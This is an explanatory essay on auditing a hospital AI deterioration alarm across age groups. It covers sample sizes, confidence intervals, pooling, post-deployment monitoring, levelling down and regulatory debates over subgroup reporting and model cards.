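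Curves are least reliable at their ends, where patients are few. If only three of the hospital's 40 events among its oldest patients were in people over 95, the curve there would depend mostly on patients in their eighties and on the analyst's choice of spline. Beyond the oldest patient, the curve has no data. *Prognosis-equivalent mapping of clinical measurements via survival analysis* (2026) reports that where splines extended past the observed data, estimates were biased and intervals missed the true value too often. Privacy rules can also limit the ages a curve covers. PTB-XL, a public collection of heart tracings, hides the exact age of anyone aged 90 or over, and *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026) had to put these patients in its top band, which starts at 80.

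A curve partially pools neighbouring ages, so it can hide a shortfall in the same way. Suppose the hospital fits a straight line to its four sensitivities, placing the bands at ages 34, 57, 72 and 85. The line is almost flat and gives a sensitivity of about 84% at age 85, because the 360 events in the younger bands outweigh the 40 in the oldest. A more flexible curve would follow the drop, but its interval at 85 would be nearly as wide as the band's own. Analysts should mark each event along the age axis and end the curve where there are no more events.

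### Enrolling extra patients

Sampling patients in proportion to their numbers requires a very large total sample to learn about a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of an audit that approves an AI system if the data show a failure rate below 5%. The system fails in 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of the population, and in 2% of cases elsewhere. An audit of 400 cases would approve it 85% of the time. If a group of that size were judged separately and its failure rate were acceptable, it would need 312 cases to have an 80% chance of approval, which would mean sampling 31,200 cases in total.

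The hospital could recruit fewer patients by adding only those aged 80 and over. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 85% and 75%, it would need about 18,700 more patients if it recruited at all ages. If it kept its 200 events at ages 65 to 79 and recruited only in the oldest band, it would need 294 events in that band, which would take about 1,590 more patients.

The extra patients would lower overall sensitivity to about 81%, so the hospital would have to weight each age band by its real share of events, as with a capped test set. Adding patients discards nobody, so the weighted figure is slightly more precise than before.

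Weighting by age is enough only if the extra patients resemble the other very old patients on the wards. If they came from a rehabilitation unit, the model's sensitivity might differ for reasons unrelated to age. Pfohl and colleagues warn that subgroup results from a sample distorted by selection may be invalid unless the analyst can state how the selection worked.

The hospital could save effort by searching its archive only for very old patients who deteriorated. That would give a sound estimate of sensitivity, but event rates, positive predictive value and calibration would be wrong without a second set of weights. Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set in a similar way, drawing up to 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. The average AUROC across labels was 0.84 in ordinary validation data and 0.79 in this set. They expected the drop because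 they had built the set to be diverse and difficult.

A hospital may have enough patients but lack their outcomes, because a specialist must read each record to decide what happened. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small set of labelled records with a large unlabelled set, using regression to fill in the missing outcomes. In two medical audits this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly the effect of doubling the number of labelled records. The method would do little for the ward alarm, because the hospital records its outcomes automatically. It is also unreliable if staff labelled mainly the records that looked serious.

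### Combining hospitals

Ten hospitals like the invented one would have 400 events at age 80 and over. If the model flagged 75% of them, a simple calculation would give a margin of error of ±4.2 points. That calculation assumes the true sensitivity is the same at every hospital, but hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and criteria for intensive care.

Suppose true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. The squared standard error of the average is then

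0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.05²/10

and the margin grows to ±5.3 points. This describes the average hospital. The range likely to contain the true sensitivity at an eleventh hospital runs from about 64% to 86%, hardly narrower than the 60% to 86% that the invented hospital got from its own 40 events. Pooling hospitals can therefore show whether a model tends to fail the very old, but each hospital learns much less about its own wards.

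The analyst should calculate the performance gap between age bands within each hospital and then average the gaps, so that differences between hospitals are not mistaken for an effect of age.

The true variation between hospitals is difficult to determine. Adu Bonsu's index of vulnerability ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, and he recommends repeating the audit at every site. But a hospital needed only 50 patients in the test data to be included, so chance must account for much of that range.

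### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that uses the model keeps collecting results. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices describes a hypothetical product whose software recalculates its accuracy every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result is outside the expected range. The example does not include a separate check by age.

If the invented hospital's test covered one year of admissions, the hospital would record 20 more events at age 80 and over every six months. At a sensitivity of 75%, the interval from 20 events runs from 53% to 89%, so a check on the latest half-year alone would be nearly useless. Pooling all results to date would work better, and at its present mix of ages the hospital would have enough data to detect a ten-point gap after a little over four years.

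Testing the data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many groups does. If the model worked equally well at every age and the hospital tested for a gap at the 5% level every six months, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten.

Drug trials limit false alarms from repeated testing with stopping rules set in advance. Pocock's rule uses the same strict threshold for every test, a p-value of about 0.011 if there are ten. O'Brien and Fleming's rule starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last test, so it loses little power by the end but would rarely catch a problem in the first year. For a safety check on very old patients, a hospital might reasonably prefer Pocock's rule, or accept more false alarms if investigating them is cheap.

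Results after deployment also differ from test results because the alarm changes what happens to patients. Suppose 40 very old patients would have deteriorated and the model flags 30 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If staff act on the alerts and prevent six deteriorations, the records will contain 34 events, of which the model flagged 24, so the recorded sensitivity drops to 71% even though the alerts helped. If alerts help younger patients more, their recorded sensitivity will fall further and the gap between age groups will seem to shrink.

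One way around this is to run the model silently, with no alerts, and compare its scores with what happens to patients. FDA's example includes a one-month trial at each site before full use, but doesn't specify that the trial is silent. In one month, the hypothetical hospital would have only three or four events in its oldest age band.

### What a good age table reports

The same FDA example includes a table of accuracy by age for an imaginary screening test in 25,000 patients. For each age band, it gives the share of patients, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value, with placeholders for the confidence intervals. Patients over 79 make up 19% of the sample, and the test's sensitivity for them is 82.1%, compared with 84% overall.

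The table does not show how many people in each band had the disease. If 20% did, as in the whole sample, about 950 patients over 79 had it and the margin is ±2.4 points. If the disease is rarer or more common at that age, the margin is different, and readers can't tell which from the percentages. The example also includes a warning that accuracy under 40 may not be "fully characterized" because only 10% of participants were that young, but 10% of 25,000 is 2,500 people. The number of them with the disease would have been more informative than their share of the sample.

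The next table gives a fuller entry for the invented hospital's oldest band. It assumes that the hospital fixed its four age bands before the test but chose the comparison with ages 65 to 79 after seeing the results.

| Item | Entry for ages 80 and over |
|---|---|
| Patients, each counted once | 250 |
| Events | 40 |
| Non-events | 210 |
| Sensitivity | 75% (30 of 40) |
| 95% interval | 60% to 86% |
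| Gap from ages 65–79 | 12 points (−2 to 26) |
| Minimum detectable gap, 80% power | About 17 points |
| Pooled estimate | 80% (71% to 88%), with a prior worth 34 of 40 |
| Age bands fixed in advance | Yes |
| Comparison fixed in advance | No, exploratory |
| Verdict | Too few events to tell whether the model is worse at this age |

The minimum detectable gap is most useful to hurried readers, who might otherwise take the interval from −2 to 26 as evidence of no gap.

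The pooled estimate and its prior should follow the unpooled estimate, so that readers don't mistake the pooled figure of 80% for the result observed in these patients. Specificity and calibration need separate entries.

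## Whether every required subgroup should have to be statistically powered

The invented hospital's entry for its oldest patients ended with the verdict that 40 events were too few to tell whether the model is worse at that age. A regulator could reject such a verdict and require enough events in every group for a firm answer. A simple argument suggests that the regulator loses either way:

1. A model's accuracy can differ between groups of patients.
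2. Rules therefore ask for results in many groups.
3. A reliable result for one group takes hundreds of events.
4. Most developers do not have hundreds of events in every group.
5. So a rule must either demand data that developers cannot get or accept results that nobody can rely on.

Accuracy can differ between age groups. The chest X-ray model's sensitivity was 46 percentage points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The other steps in the argument need more care, starting with the number of groups.

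### The number of groups and events

If a rule lists four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups, combining them gives 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 groups. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 75% between two groups of equal size takes about 250 events in each, so 40 groups need 10,000 events, or 100,000 patients if one in ten has the outcome.

A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests would raise the requirement to about 530 events in each group.

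Both figures assume that the groups are equally common. At the hospital, a tenth of the events occur in the oldest band. If women account for half of those, and 2% of the women belong to the smallest ethnic group, only one event in 1,000 comes from women over 80 in that ethnic group. A developer can avoid such tiny groups by reporting one characteristic at a time, which leaves 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 groups.

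| Requirement | Events in total | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 250 events in each of 40 equal groups, outcome in 10% of patients | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, corrected for 40 tests | about 21,000 | about 210,000 |
| 250 events in the smallest of 40 groups, at the hospital's mix | 250,000 | about 3.7 million |
| 250 events in the smallest of 11 groups, at the hospital's mix | 12,500 | about 183,000 |
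| 250 events in the oldest band, at the hospital's mix | 2,500 | about 37,000 |

A large hospital network could meet the last requirement and perhaps the one above it, but no hospital could wait for 3.7 million patients. However, reporting only 11 groups could hide a fault confined to very old women of one ethnicity, because it would barely change any of the 11 results.

A reliable result takes hundreds of events only for some purposes. Seventy events in each age band are enough to detect a 20-point gap in sensitivity, while checking that the predicted risks are right on average to within a tenth takes more than 300. A confidence interval can be reported for any number of events. For the hospital's oldest patients, who had 40 events, a sensitivity of "between 60% and 86%" correctly describes the evidence.

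Most developers do lack the events, since a typical test of an FDA-reviewed device involves only about 300 patients.

The argument's last step wrongly assumes that nobody can rely on an imprecise result. A regulator can accept imprecise results if readers can see how imprecise they are. Whether it should do so depends on what happens to patients in the meantime, which people dispute even when they agree about the statistics.

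### Reporting every group and requiring power only for claims

FDA's draft guidance takes this position, and the TRIPOD+AI checklist for researchers is close to it. The main advantage of this approach is that forty events from one hospital are weak evidence, but if ten hospitals publish their counts, someone can combine them. Reporting the counts also takes little extra work, since a developer that has tested its model already has the data for the table.

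In the draft, FDA seeks evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including age groups. This requires larger samples than FDA recommends. Showing that two groups do similarly well takes an equivalence test, with about 870 events in each group at a margin of five percentage points. A manufacturer with "reasonable numbers of patients" will have far fewer.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the two main trade associations for device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked FDA to tailor its draft guidance to different types of device. They objected that the draft concentrates on complex AI and does not address simpler systems. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reported that two major associations also found the draft partly redundant.

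It makes sense to tailor much of the paperwork to a model's complexity, but a simple model can also perform poorly in older patients, as the National Early Warning Score appears to.

The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, took the opposite view. It listed consistency in patient outcomes among the challenges that AI raises and said strong regulatory oversight was needed. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) praised the draft's comprehensive approach and stressed the need to control bias and monitor performance.

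Critics of this position worry most that a busy purchasing committee might read "no significant difference" as "works equally well". The remedy is to state explicitly when there are too few data to tell. US drug labels have done this since the late 1990s. If a drug's trials included too few people aged 65 or over, the company must state on the label that the trials could not show whether older patients respond differently. A manufacturer of a ward alarm could print a similar sentence about the over-80s.

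False alarms are the opposite worry. With 11 groups, the chance of at least one could reach 43%. A regulator that withdrew products on such evidence would do harm. But if a significant gap only requires the developer to retest that group on new patients, a false alarm takes some staff time.

### Requiring a minimum number in selected groups

A regulator could instead require enough data only for the few groups in which errors are most likely or most harmful. Patients over 80 on a hospital ward would meet both criteria, because illness may show differently in them and they deteriorate most often.

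Drug regulators and companies took a similar approach in 1993, when the body that sets their common standards, now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), issued guideline E7 on testing medicines in older people. For a drug that treats a condition found in old age but not unique to it, E7 recommends including at least 100 patients aged 65 or over, which ICH considered usually enough to detect clinically important differences.

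A trial with 100 older patients can detect only large differences between age groups. If a side effect occurs in 10% of younger patients, the trial has 80% power to detect a higher rate in older patients only if that rate is about 19% or more, even with unlimited younger patients. A company could also fill the older group entirely with people in their late sixties. In 2010, ICH added questions and answers to E7 that ask for more than 100 older patients, drawn from the whole range of old age.

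A subgroup with many patients can also give an imprecise result if few of them have the event being studied. The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's covid-19 vaccine, published in 2020, included about 1,500 people aged 75 or over in its efficacy analysis, 15 times the E7 minimum. Only five of them caught covid-19, all in the placebo group, so the 95% interval for efficacy at that age ran from −13% to 100%. Regulators still authorised the vaccine for this age group, largely because it worked so well in younger people, and later studies of vaccinated populations found that it protected older people too.

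ICH guideline E11 (2000) suggests five age ranges for children but sets no minimum number of participants for any of them. Since 2003, US law has usually required companies seeking approval for a new drug to study it in children, but FDA can waive this requirement where patients are too few. If the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in adults and children, FDA can also let the company infer the drug's benefit from adult trials and study only dose and safety in children. A separate law gives companies six more months of market protection for doing paediatric studies. Together these laws have added information about children to roughly a thousand drug labels.

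The children's rules worked better than a numerical requirement alone would have, I think because they combined a duty and a reward with the option of inferring benefit from adults, which is a form of partial pooling.

The same inference is riskier for a ward alarm, since a toddler's normal pulse would look like an emergency in an adult.

The task is easier for prediction models in one respect, because a validation study usually needs only patients' records, while a drug trial exposes frail people to an untested treatment. But the minimum subgroup size has to be set as a number of events. At the invented hospital, 100 patients aged 80 and over would include 16 who deteriorate. If the model flagged 12 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 51% to 90%.

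Collecting at least 250 events in the oldest band would take the invented hospital about six years and the hospital in Rome, which has 123 such events a year, about two. Large companies can buy access to many hospitals' records, but a small developer may not be able to. The burden is greater where a specialist has to read each record to establish the outcome. At ten minutes a record, one specialist would take about seven working weeks to read the records of the 1,590 extra patients needed to detect a ten-point gap, and about ten years to read those of the 100,000 patients needed for 40 groups.

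Requiring statistical power for only a few groups therefore removes most of the cost. Regulators could reduce the rest by letting a developer sell the product with a printed warning and a deadline for the missing results, as the FDA does when it defers paediatric studies. Hospitals could also build one shared test set of very old patients and charge developers to use it. They would have to hide the records from developers, who would otherwise tune their models to them.

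### Levelling down

A developer can comply with a rule that limits the gap between two groups by making the model worse for the group it serves better. The hospital's model flagged 174 of 200 events at ages 65 to 79. Raising the threshold for that band until the model flagged only 150 would lower its sensitivity to 75%, the same as in the oldest band. This would close the gap, but 24 more patients would deteriorate without an alert, and patients in the oldest band would be no safer.

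Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues criticise strict equality for this reason. They compared ways of offering a diabetes prevention programme to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, measuring benefit as the equivalent number of healthy people per 10,000. Offering the programme to a random 5% narrowed the gap in benefit between Asian and white participants by 25 per 10,000, but left both groups worse off because so many people received it needlessly. Using a model that included ethnicity narrowed the gap by 48 and left every ethnic group better off. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk among Asian participants and benefited them less.

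Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend raising the benefit of the worst-served group instead. When resources are unlimited, this does not harm the other groups, because the developer can choose the best model for each group separately. But a ward team can answer only a limited number of alerts, so extra alerts for one age band may delay the response to another. In their second example, which limited lung scans to 3% or 1% of people, moving scans towards the most deprived fifth changed the overall benefit very little.

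A rule can remove the incentive to level down by testing each group against a fixed minimum instead of against another group. If the minimum sensitivity were 80%, the hospital would gain nothing by raising the threshold for patients aged 65 to 79. The rule would also need a minimum specificity, because otherwise the hospital could pass by flagging almost everyone.

### Restricting the model to groups with evidence

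A stricter regulator could bar the use of a model in any age group in which the developer has not shown that it works. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which profits from the sale, and give it a reason to collect the data.

If a model is switched off for an age group because the sample is too small, the patients who lose out are often those who would benefit most from it. Suppose the hospital's model has a specificity of 90% at age 80 and over, and staff would accept nine false alarms to catch one deterioration. Among the 250 patients, the model flags 30 who deteriorate and 21 who do not. Its net benefit is 30 − 21/9, or about 28, which is equivalent to catching 28 deteriorations with no false alarms. If its true sensitivity were only 60%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the net benefit would still be about 22, compared with zero if the alarm were switched off.

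Lower accuracy is therefore a poor reason to withhold an alarm that adds to ordinary care, but it can be a good reason if the alarm replaces some of that care. If nurses do fewer routine checks because they rely on the software, and those checks would have caught 32 of the 40 deteriorations, a model that catches 30 makes the oldest patients worse off. Restricting the model's use makes sense in that situation, and also in cases like the toddler's pulse, where there is a known reason to expect the model to fail.

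Written restrictions may not change practice either. For decades most drug labels had little or no information about children, and doctors prescribed the drugs to children anyway, with little guidance on dose. A hospital might likewise leave a ward alarm running for all patients, including the excluded group. A restriction is more useful if the developer has to run the model silently in that group to collect the evidence needed to lift it.

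### Ending mandatory reporting

The US health IT office, ONC, has gone furthest in the other direction, proposing to abolish model cards altogether rather than singling out results by age (Federal Register, 2025). A year after developers began supplying the cards, ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It had predicted that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by steering hospitals to better sepsis models, but it now saw no sign of such benefits. Developers had complained that technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to supply the cards. ONC also cited an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

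The EHR Association (2026), which represents the companies that had to produce model cards, claimed in a letter that clinicians lacked time for them. The association welcomed the final rule in October, saying that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Pennic puts the estimated savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, equivalent to $108.1 million a year indefinitely, so the saving from dropping model cards must be smaller.

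In its main argument, ONC treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, a familiar mistake in subgroup testing. Nobody had set up a study of whether hospitals used the cards, and one year is a short time to judge a ten-year forecast.

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a public comment. Its inquiry into hospital algorithms, begun in 2022, had found that many hospitals could not see how vendors had built their tools and relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. It argued that ONC should improve the cards if some clinicians struggled with them. On uneven regulation, it pointed out that nearly all acute care hospitals use certified software, so the certification standard affects the whole market.

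The inquiry concerned race and ethnicity, not age. It began before the model cards existed, so it shows that hospitals wanted information but not that the cards supplied it. The survey's respondents belonged to a coalition that promotes model cards, and their valuing transparency does not show that they use it.

Supporters of the repeal can reply that hospitals may still ask for this information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items of the old model card into their purchase contracts and demand them again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on that, but a small rural hospital, whose patients are often older, has much less bargaining power. Contracts also tend to keep results private, so nobody can pool one hospital's 40 events with another's.
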